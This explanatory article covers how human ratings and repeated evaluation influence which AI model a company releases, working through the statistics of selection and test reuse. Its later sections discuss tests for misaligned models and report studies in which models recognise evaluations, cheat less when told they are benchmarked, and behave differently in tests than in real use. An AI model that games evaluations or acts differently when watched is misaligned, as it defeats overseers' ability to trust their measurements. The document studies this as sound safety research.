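# How human evaluation data shapes AI models without being used to train them

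## What human evaluation is and how it can influence a model

In human evaluation, people judge the outputs of an AI model, usually for pay and according to written guidelines. AI companies use thousands of these people, usually called raters, and hire most of them through contractors. In September 2025 a Google spokesperson told the Guardian that raters' feedback on Gemini, Google's chatbot, helps the company measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Such a statement can be true even if the company uses the ratings to decide which model to release, because it can act on a score without using it to train a model.

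### Google's statement and the people it concerned

Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes the Guardian's interviews with contract workers about their conditions. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, had hired thousands of raters in the United States at $16 to $21 an hour. They checked Gemini's answers for accuracy and inappropriate content, sometimes in fields they knew nothing about, such as astrophysics or medicine. They worked to tight deadlines under guidelines that changed quickly, and one rater said nobody had warned her that the job involved distressing material. Google's reply addressed how much such workers contribute to its models, not their working conditions.

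Google had used nearly the same words nine months earlier. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in GlobalLogic's instructions. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics; now they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. This raised the worry that uninformed ratings would make Gemini worse. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reprinted a statement from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara, who said that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well the systems work. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported Google's response that the new instruction need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since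 raters were to judge only what they understood. In 2025 Google widened the denial from "algorithms" to "algorithms or models". Both times it denied only direct influence, and "directly" can mean several things.

According to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which draws on reporting by WIRED, the contractors rated, rewrote and tested responses from Gemini and from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search. From 2023 Google also built up a group of "super raters", many with advanced degrees, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. The rewriting matters because a rewritten answer is an example of what the model should have produced, and developers routinely train models on such examples. Google's two statements do not make clear what happened to the rewrites. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers that accompany it explain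 that human reviewers assess Gemini's responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' future responses. Neither specifies whether these reviewers and the "quality raters" are the same people, so the notice does not contradict the statement.

Many raters believed they were training the model. A former Gemini worker, an English scholar, told The Christian Science Monitor that the work resembled grading a plagiarised school paper and that "the robot requires a lot of training". In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, about 1,800 GlobalLogic raters described themselves as essential to the accuracy and safety of Google's AI. The union and the advocacy group TechEquity also surveyed 160 American data workers, not all of them Gemini raters. The survey, published as the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found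 that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

These beliefs are weak evidence of what Google did with the ratings. Raters see a prompt, a response and a form, but not what happens after they submit the form. "We had no idea where it was going," one of them told the Guardian. The people who could see where it was going worked at Google, and they have mostly given the public short statements.

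The Nation (2025) printed an outside organiser's estimate that between seven and ten contracting firms supply Google with up to 12,000 AI workers. Other AI companies also use human evaluators. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and rate and critique a set of responses. OpenAI's rival Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to another document, described in Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors.

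### How a company builds a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Building one starts with pretraining, in which a learning algorithm has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is off. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

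Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people and existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

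Some reward signals come from raters. In the report *Gemma* (2024), on a family of small open models, Google's engineers describe collecting pairs of responses for which raters had marked a preference, and fitting a reward function to them under the Bradley-Terry model. This is a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

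$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73% for the higher-scoring response. The scoring function is fitted to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then trains against that function, which can score millions of responses that no human will read. Newer systems add other sources of reward. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions verifiable rewards, for answers a program can check, and rewards that another model generates.

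Post-training has many settings, and changing them changes the model. OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately and combine the promising ones into one updated model. Each version that might be released is called a candidate. The company evaluates its candidates and then makes a launch decision, which is whether to release a candidate, hold it back or return it for changes.

### Training signal and evaluation data

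Raters may do exactly the same work in post-training and in the tests before launch. What separates the two uses is what an algorithm does with the result. In its simplest form, one step of training is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the data, $L$ for a measure of how badly the model does on that data, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the algorithm moves the other way. Data that enter this computation are a training signal. Evaluation data enter a different one: somebody runs the finished model on a set of prompts, collects the judgments and averages them into a score, and $\theta$ stays as it was.

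Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes using human preferences for both training and evaluation. Raters' preferences between candidate responses train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot. The paper separately describes raters comparing two models blind to measure performance. A rater could not tell from the task whether it was for training or evaluation.

It can be hard to tell whether a human judgment is a training signal. When Google's engineers translated training examples into other languages, at least three raters judged each translation, and the example stayed in the training mixture only if a majority found it accurate. The training algorithm didn't take the verdicts as input, but dropping an example is the same as multiplying its share of $L$ by zero, so it makes sense to count the verdicts as a training signal. The engineers also built automated evaluators that imitate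 human preferences. Human judgments used to fit such an evaluator are a training signal for the evaluator. They are also a training signal for the chatbot if the evaluator's scores serve as rewards, but not if the scores serve only as test results.

### The forms human evaluation takes

In the simplest form of human evaluation, a rater scores a single response against guidelines. OpenAI, for instance, told its contractors that responses should grasp the user's intent, help accurately and sound "appropriately warm". Raters can also use a checklist. In one Gemini test, they marked whether responses to complex prompts obeyed each separate instruction. The same judgments can give quite different impressions depending on how they are counted. The strongest version followed 87.4% of the instructions but obeyed every instruction in only 54.1% of the prompts.

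In a side-by-side test, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Google, for example, has raters compare current search results with the results a proposed change would produce. For Gemini, Google converted each choice to a number between −1.5 and 1.5 and averaged the numbers, so that zero meant no preference.

Anyone with a browser can also evaluate models on the website LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. LMArena uses the votes to rank models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 122 points over its predecessor, and presented this as a sign of progress. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about two in three votes against the predecessor.

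Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff spend time using a candidate model and report how it behaves. OpenAI calls these tests "vibe checks". An A/B test gives a small share of users the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use with those of other users.

Many organisations now have AI models do part of this judging. In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing these AI judges. According to Lagonsin's (2026) summary of it, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, they can favour longer answers, react to the order of the options and score related models more generously.

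### Four routes from ratings to the released model

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for cooking questions and has three candidate models. Raters score each model's answers to the same 300 questions from 1 to 5. Model A answers briefly and averages 3.9, Model B explains the reasons behind each step and averages 4.2, and Model C averages 4.0. The company tells the press that the ratings only measure quality.

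It then releases B. The ratings did not change B's parameters, which were final before rating began, but the public now has a chattier cooking assistant than it would have had with A. A change that comes from choosing among candidates by score is a selection effect. *Gemini* describes using human evaluation of image questions for "model comparison and selection". Not every such test decides a release, though. *Gemma* reports a test in which raters compared the final release candidates with a model from the French company Mistral on about 1,000 prompts. The larger Gemma won 61.2% of the time. The smaller one won 45% against the Mistral model, which was much bigger, and Google still released it.

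Ratings have more influence when engineers use them to plan the next experiment, not just to choose among existing candidates. The cooking company's engineers review the low scores and notice that A lost points wherever it didn't explain its advice, such as why dough has to rest. They commission more explanatory answers for the next round of fine-tuning, and candidates D, E and F all explain at length. The new training data contains no ratings, but it exists because of how the engineers interpreted them.

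The *Gemma* report describes a version of this that used an automatic rater instead of people. Engineers tuned hyperparameters (training settings that people choose and the algorithm does not learn) with the help of the rater's side-by-side comparisons. Developers have long known the side effect, which *Datasets*, part of Google's machine learning course, describes as test sets "wearing out" with repeated use. Developers use each set of results to make their next choice, so after enough rounds the candidates suit those particular questions better than they suit cooking questions in general.

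A company can also rewrite its targets. The cooking company's style guide asks for brief answers. After raters prefer the long answers in two rounds, a manager changes the guide to ask for "the background a home cook needs". The people who write example answers then follow the new text, and so do the raters, who will mark a short answer down even if they would once have liked it.

OpenAI has tried a deliberate form of this with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to a prompt by their own preference, and a reasoning model ranked the same four according to the Spec, so that OpenAI could find where people's preferences differed from the Spec. The company expected to adopt fewer changes at the higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. An earlier revision had incorporated feedback on the first version and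 lessons from real-world use. At the time of that revision, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input.

Choosing, steering and rewriting all leave the ratings themselves out of training, so the cooking company's claim to the press is still true if taken narrowly. But the company has kept its 900 scores, and a year later a different team that needs preference data for a reward model finds them. Three scored answers to a question make three pairs, so the old test supplies up to 900 comparisons, or fewer if some answers tied. Once the team fits a reward model to these comparisons and uses it to train the chatbot, the evaluation data become a training signal, and the company's claim, accurate when it was made, is no longer true.

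The same kind of data can be used to evaluate and train models at the same time. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a measure in its A/B tests, and in an April 2025 update it also added such feedback as a reward signal. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, which makes reuse possible but does not show that it happens.

Along every route, the company ends up aiming at what it was measuring, which tends to make the measure less reliable. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The cooking raters first rewarded explanation because answers that explained more were also more careful. Once the engineers aim for explanation itself, they can get it without the care. The average score still goes up, even though a user who only wants the oven temperature has to scroll past three paragraphs about roasting.

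## The mathematics of choosing a model by its ratings

The cooking company picked one model out of three. With ten or a hundred candidates, the same ratings would have more influence on which model it released. Probability theory gives the size of that influence, under assumptions that experiments have partly tested.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Engineers use the term best-of-N for testing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the cooking company does this with ten candidates and a 100-point scale. Each candidate's score $X$ is a sum,

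$$X = T + E,$$

where $T$ is its true quality and $E$ is noise. True quality means the average score the candidate would earn from endlessly many raters on endlessly many cooking questions. The noise arises because the company tests it on a few hundred questions with whichever raters happen to be working. Let true quality vary between candidates with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3 points, and noise with one of 4 points. If the two are independent, their variances, which are the squares of these numbers, add up to 9 + 16 = 25. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that quality and noise both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

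To find how far the best of ten scores lies above the average, take N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One draw falls below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, so all N fall below it with probability $\Phi(z)^N$. The derivative of that expression is the density of the largest draw, and averaging $z$ over this density gives the expected maximum,

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{N-1} \, dz,$$

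where $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve. For ten draws the integral comes to about 1.54. The company can therefore expect its top candidate to score 1.54 × 5, or about 7.7 points, above the average candidate.

Only part of this lead is real, because a candidate that had good luck is more likely to come first. The noise has nothing to do with quality, so the covariance of $T$ and $X$ is simply the variance of $T$, which is 9. Dividing it by the variance of $X$ gives the slope of the best prediction of quality from score:

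$$\mathbb{E}[T - \mu \mid X] = \frac{9}{25}(X - \mu) = 0.36\,(X - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates. A point of lead in the scores is worth 0.36 points of quality on average. Of the winner's 7.7 points, about 2.8 are real and 4.9 are luck, and if the company tested the winner again on new questions, it should expect the lead to shrink to 2.8.

The choice was still worth making. A random pick would have gained nothing on average, and choosing with a perfect test would have gained 1.54 × 3, or 4.6 points, so choosing with the noisy test achieved 60% of the possible gain. But the company should not announce a lead of 7.7 points.

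The company could improve on this result in two ways. It could test a hundred candidates, which raises the expected maximum to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the winner's measured lead to 12.5 points, of which 4.5 are real. Or it could keep its ten candidates and halve the noise by collecting four times as many ratings on four times as many questions. The winner's measured lead then falls to 5.5 points, but the real part rises to 3.8.

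Statisticians call the part of the lead that comes from luck the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on every sample, and recorded how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they found that luck inflated the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

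To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Programs grade SWE-bench, so its noise comes from the particular tasks in the set, not from raters, and a company's private tests have the same problem. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

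### How an unmeasured trait moves

True quality, as defined above, is whatever raters would reward on average if there were enough of them. That may include things the company does not want. Suppose that candidates differ in how much they flatter the user, that nobody measures flattery, and that it has a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings. Perhaps raters like compliments, or perhaps the training that makes a model helpful also makes it gushing. The arithmetic is the same in either case. A candidate whose score lies one standard deviation above average will on average lie 0.3 standard deviations above average in flattery. The winner's score lies $m_N$ standard deviations above average, so its expected flattery, in standard deviations, is

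$$\rho \, m_N = 0.3 \times 1.54 \approx 0.46,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. In a field of candidates ordered by flattery, a shift of this size takes the company from the middle to about the 68th percentile. The same formula covers every other trait of the candidates. A trait with a negative correlation, such as brevity in the cooking example, declines.

Hiring more raters does not prevent this. If flattery is uncorrelated with the noise, its correlation with true quality must be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because noise weakens the correlation observed in the scores. Halving the noise raises the observed correlation to about 0.42, and choosing the highest-rated of ten candidates then raises flattery by 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.46. More ratings reduce the noise but leave the tastes that raters share, so selection favors those tastes more strongly.

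Choosing once has a modest effect, but the effect becomes large when the company repeats the procedure, building ten new candidates from the last winner each time. If the new candidates differ from one another as much as the old ones did, and flattery remains as strongly correlated with the ratings, five rounds raise flattery by 5 × 0.46, or about 2.3 standard deviations. The company's typical product is then more flattering than about 99% of the original candidates. If the company had built the same number of candidates, fifty, all at once and kept the highest-rated one, flattery would have risen by only 0.67 standard deviations. Repeated selection has a larger effect because each round starts where the last one ended, as it does when engineers develop a model over several versions.

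### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have used this calculation since the 1930s. If the animals a breeder keeps exceed the herd's average by $S$ in some trait, the next generation gains

$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. In the cooking example $S$ is 7.7 points, $h^2$ is 0.36 and $R$ is 2.8. Breeders also know about the movement of unmeasured traits, which they call a correlated response. The analogy is imperfect in one way that favours the company. A calf is not a copy of its mother, whereas the released model is an exact copy of the winning candidate, so in a single choice the only loss between $S$ and $R$ comes from measurement.

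*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applied the equation to AI systems that improve themselves and tested where it fails. In the experiments, a language model from the Qwen family repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries or solving school mathematics problems. In each round it wrote four new versions. A program scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one. Each version's actual quality was measured on a further 600 items that played no part in the choice. The experiments changed instructions rather than parameters, but keeping the best-scoring version is the same operation in both cases.

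For a single choice on fresh items, the theory's predictions were close on average. Hu and Tang examined 72 rewrites that the system had accepted in the first round, and compared the predicted exaggeration of the improvement with the actual exaggeration in their scores. With 16 test items, the scores exaggerated the improvement by an average of 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average was 3.2 against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points. The share of the winner's lead over the other versions that remained on the held-out items also varied widely, from 1% to 51% with 16 test items.

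The five-round calculation assumes that new candidates are on average as good as the winner they come from, and this assumption held up less well in these experiments. The first rewrite of a crude instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and the average rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse. A company whose changes are mostly harmful gains much less from each round than the equation predicts.

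A company that chooses models by their ratings can release a worse model and record an improvement. If a candidate is truly 4 points worse than the current model and the comparison has a noise of 4 points, the candidate will win by luck about 16% of the time, and when it does, its average measured advantage will be about 2 points. Hu and Tang prove that if all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test items, quality drifts downward even though every accepted change measured as a gain.

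The formula also assumed that quality was normally distributed, but a few rewrites were catastrophic, which gave the distribution a long lower tail. Much of the spread in quality came from these failures, which nobody would have released anyway. Under the normal assumption, a wide spread implies that the test can tell good candidates apart, so the formula overstated how much of the winner's lead was real.

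The noise was also not fully independent across candidates. All the versions in a round were compared with the same current instruction, so if that instruction had scored unluckily low, they all looked like improvements. Hu and Tang estimate that this shared error made up roughly half of the variance. It doesn't affect which candidate ranks first, but it does affect whether that candidate appears to beat the model already in use.

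When a company reuses a test, a version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later versions have to beat it. This can prevent the company from accepting bad changes, but also good ones. The luck also inflates the reported result. At the end of runs that reused a 16-item test, the final version's score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a 256-item test. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used in any choice removed the average exaggeration, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

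Hu and Tang did not measure flattery or anything like it, so the figure of 2.3 standard deviations is still only a calculation. Their results suggest that the gain in quality over several rounds will usually be smaller than the simple formula predicts. The side effects may also be smaller, depending on how engineers generate new candidates and whether raters keep rewarding each increase in flattery as much as the first.

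### Measuring the strength of selection

Information theory supplies a simple measure of selection that does not depend on the trait in question. Choosing one of $N$ candidates takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For ten candidates, that is about 3.3 bits. The limit is the same even if the raters filled in thousands of forms, because the forms affect the released model through this choice only by determining which of the ten candidates is picked.

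Training can absorb far more information from ratings than selection can. The cooking company used at most 1.6 bits of information from its raters when it chose Model B. When the other team later used the same scores as preference data, each of the 300 questions supplied a ranking of three answers. Without ties, there are six possible rankings, so each question could provide up to 2.6 bits, and the whole set up to about 775 bits. Real training would not absorb all of it, but the difference between the two maximums is large enough to explain why people treat selection as the milder use of ratings.

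Bits are an imperfect measure because they don't reflect how the candidates were produced. Five successive choices, each among ten candidates, take 16.6 bits, the same as one choice among 100,000. But the single choice would raise flattery by about 1.3 standard deviations and the five rounds by 2.3, because each round creates new variation around the last winner.

The other common measure compares the winner with a random candidate. Rank every candidate the company might have built by score, and let $v$ be a candidate's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere, so $v$ has density 1. The best of N has density $N v^{N-1}$, which piles up near the top. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is then

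$$D = \int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For ten candidates, the formula gives 1.40 nats, or about 2.0 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence for a chatbot that writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The bound is exact when no two answers tie. If the chatbot gives the same answer every time, choosing among ten copies changes nothing, so the divergence is zero. The same reasoning applies to a company choosing among ten nearly identical candidates.

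The divergence also limits how far selection can shift traits nobody has thought of. If a trait follows a normal distribution among the candidates, selection can move its average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. For one choice among ten the limit is 1.67, and a trait that matched the ratings perfectly would move by 1.54. A cruder limit follows from the density, which never exceeds N. Choosing the best of ten makes any kind of model at most ten times as likely, so a defect that occurs in one candidate in a thousand has at most a 1% chance of reaching users.

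The table applies these formulas to the cooking example, with the same spread of quality and noise and a correlation of 0.3 for flattery.

| Candidates | Winner's lead in score (points) | Real gain (points) | Rise in flattery (standard deviations) | Bits | Divergence bound (natural units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 0.46 | 3.3 | 1.40 |
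| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 6.6 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 10.0 | 5.91 |

Choosing from a thousand candidates instead of ten only about doubles the rise in flattery. A company that chooses once from a large field therefore has less reason to worry about flattery than one that chooses from a few candidates every month.

### Choosing by a test and training on it

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that choosing a model by a test differs in kind from training on the test. In his example, a company wants an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The company has a list of training ideas, but only 10% of the models they produce are aligned. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to fool, because a small change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails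 would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

The company could put the test into training and penalise the model for failing. MacDermott expects this to achieve very little, because the learning algorithm makes the smallest change that removes the penalty, and that change lets a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Every model would then pass, but the chance that a given model is aligned may still be 10%. He concedes that this step is a judgement about how training behaves and does not follow from the mathematics.

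Alternatively, the company could train a model without the test and apply the test only at the end. If the model fails, the company discards it and draws another idea from the list, repeating this until a model passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. The company is drawing at random from the models that pass, so by Bayes' rule the model it ends up with has a 50% chance of being aligned.

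MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first person who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence, and the first person to respond looks up the translation on a chatbot. The test is the same, but Bob's applicants can prepare for it. A company that detects misalignment can discard the model and start again. MacDermott was answering people who thought its only options were to stop developing AI or train against the detector.

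The limits on selection support his distinction. Best-of-N can only return a model that the company might have built anyway, and it can raise the odds of any kind of model only by a limited amount. Training has no such limit, and can produce a model that games the test in a way no candidate would have without that training. But selection can still have a large effect. In the example, the test raised the chance that the company would release an aligned model from 10% to 50% without changing any parameters. Anyone who relies on selection to make models safer has accepted that evaluation changes which model people get.

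One objection is that a model that passes may still be unlikely to be aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. Several weak tests could together be as informative as a strong one if they fail independently. In the original example, a second independent test of the same accuracy would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. But independence is hard to establish, since tests designed by the same people may well miss the same problems.

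The training ideas may not be independent either. They come from one research community and tend to share its assumptions, so quite possibly most of them work or almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list produces an aligned model and a 90% chance that none does. A company that keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, and the chance that the model is aligned is 10%, exactly what MacDermott feared from training. The number of failures is then stronger evidence than the final pass. Aligned models pass nine times out of ten, so a model that passes after several others have failed is almost certainly misaligned.

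For ordinary product development, the most important objection is that engineers change what failed rather than drawing new ideas at random, as the cooking company did after reading its low scores. MacDermott acknowledges that earlier results guide developers' search, but he thinks the process is still much closer to random search than to training, and that overfitting to such tests has been a smaller problem in practice. How much this guidance matters depends on how it changes the share of misaligned models that pass. If the engineers' fixes let half of the misaligned models pass, instead of a tenth, a model that passes has only a 17% chance of being aligned. The engineers could cause this without bad intent, simply by repairing whatever the test flagged.

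A reply to MacDermott disputes the idea that a company should always keep its test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)},$$

where $A$ means that the model is aligned. The first factor on the right describes how well the test separates good models from bad ones, and the second describes how many good models there are to begin with. Training on the test usually damages the first factor. It may also improve the second. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the company would do better than the 50% it gets by resampling, even though the test would have become useless.

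Whether this happens depends partly on timing. Rewarding good behaviour on a test might shape a model's goals early in training, before they have settled, but later it might only teach the model to behave well on the test. Repeated training can also be expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so the company needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one that does. In the reply's hypothetical, each run costs $10 billion. The reply recommends using good tests on cheap trial runs to identify and drop the ideas that produce bad models.

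That advice amounts to guided search, which is what weakens MacDermott's argument. The disagreement is about what engineers learn when a model fails the test. Guidance raises the share of good candidates if engineers learn which methods produce aligned models, but it raises the share of bad candidates that pass if they learn what the test detects. Neither side offers measurements of this, and the reply's equation is correct either way. The equation does show that keeping a test out of training keeps its measurements useful but doesn't guarantee the best model.

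Companies face the same choice with human ratings. Training on the ratings may produce a better chatbot than only using them to select a model, but the company can then no longer trust those ratings to reveal flattery.

### When models recognise the test

Resampling works in MacDermott's example because misaligned models fail the test 90% of the time. A misaligned model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves better then, is more likely to pass, even if nobody has trained it on the test. If all misaligned models did this, they would all pass, and a model that passed would still have about a 10% chance of being aligned.

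Recent models often consider that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives figures from AISI's work. In 96% of runs in one pre-launch test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

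The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring the change in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its safety audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct the test scores.

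*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence of an effect. peralice gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single artificial task, and calls the result very tentative.

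*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, seems to point the other way. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted performance in the opposite direction from a correct one.

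The two results are compatible, since peralice's line also told the model what the benchmark measured. Selection may therefore depend on whether a model can guess what the evaluators are looking for. A company that chooses by score may reject a safe model because it guessed wrong, or mistake an unsafe model for a safe one because it guessed right.

Like flattery, the ability to guess may vary between models. If this ability has a correlation of 0.3 with the test scores, each choice among ten candidates raises it by the same 0.46 standard deviations, and the company selects for models that its own test evaluates less reliably.

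## Experiments on reused tests and on selection versus training

Most of the calculations above assumed new questions for every choice. But new questions cost money, and scores on different questions are hard to compare, so developers usually keep a test and run each new model on it. From every score, they learn a little about the particular questions in the test, which they can use when they build the next model. Statisticians call it adaptive overfitting when scores on a reused test rise faster than real quality for this reason.

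### How a reused test leaks information

Suppose a test has $n$ questions, each marked right or wrong, and a developer has $k$ models. If the developer fixed all the models before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any measured accuracy is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k \, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

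Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

The error bound depends on $k$ only through a logarithm, so it grows slowly as more models are tested. With 4,000 questions and 95% confidence, a single model's score is within 2.1 points of its true value. For a thousand models, all the scores are within 3.6 points of their true values, and for a million, all are within 4.7.

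This guarantee fails once the developer builds models in response to earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on a machine learning contest. Contest sites such as Kaggle keep the correct answers secret, score submissions on one part of the test for a public leaderboard, and use the other part for the final ranking. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and submits random answers to yes-or-no questions. By luck, about half of the submissions score above 50%. The attacker discards the rest and answers each question by a majority vote of the remaining submissions. Each remaining submission agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

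If the attacker makes 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 questions and sees only their scores, not the correct answers, the best submission should score about 52.6%. The majority vote should score about 61%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that the error from this attack grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, but only as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$ for models fixed in advance.

An honest analyst can get a misleading test score by reusing the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation with 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. The simulated analyst trained on half of the cases and reserved the other half, the holdout set, for testing. As a precaution, the analyst used only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both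 halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a program for predicting the label. The program predicted over 63% of the labels correctly on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data. The precaution caused the error, because the analyst had used the holdout set to pick attributes and so picked those that happened to fit it.

### Two ways to limit the leak

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout set. Developers can study the training data freely, but they can consult the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout, which handles each model in these steps:

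1. It computes the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the score held up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out it stops answering, and the developer needs new holdout data.

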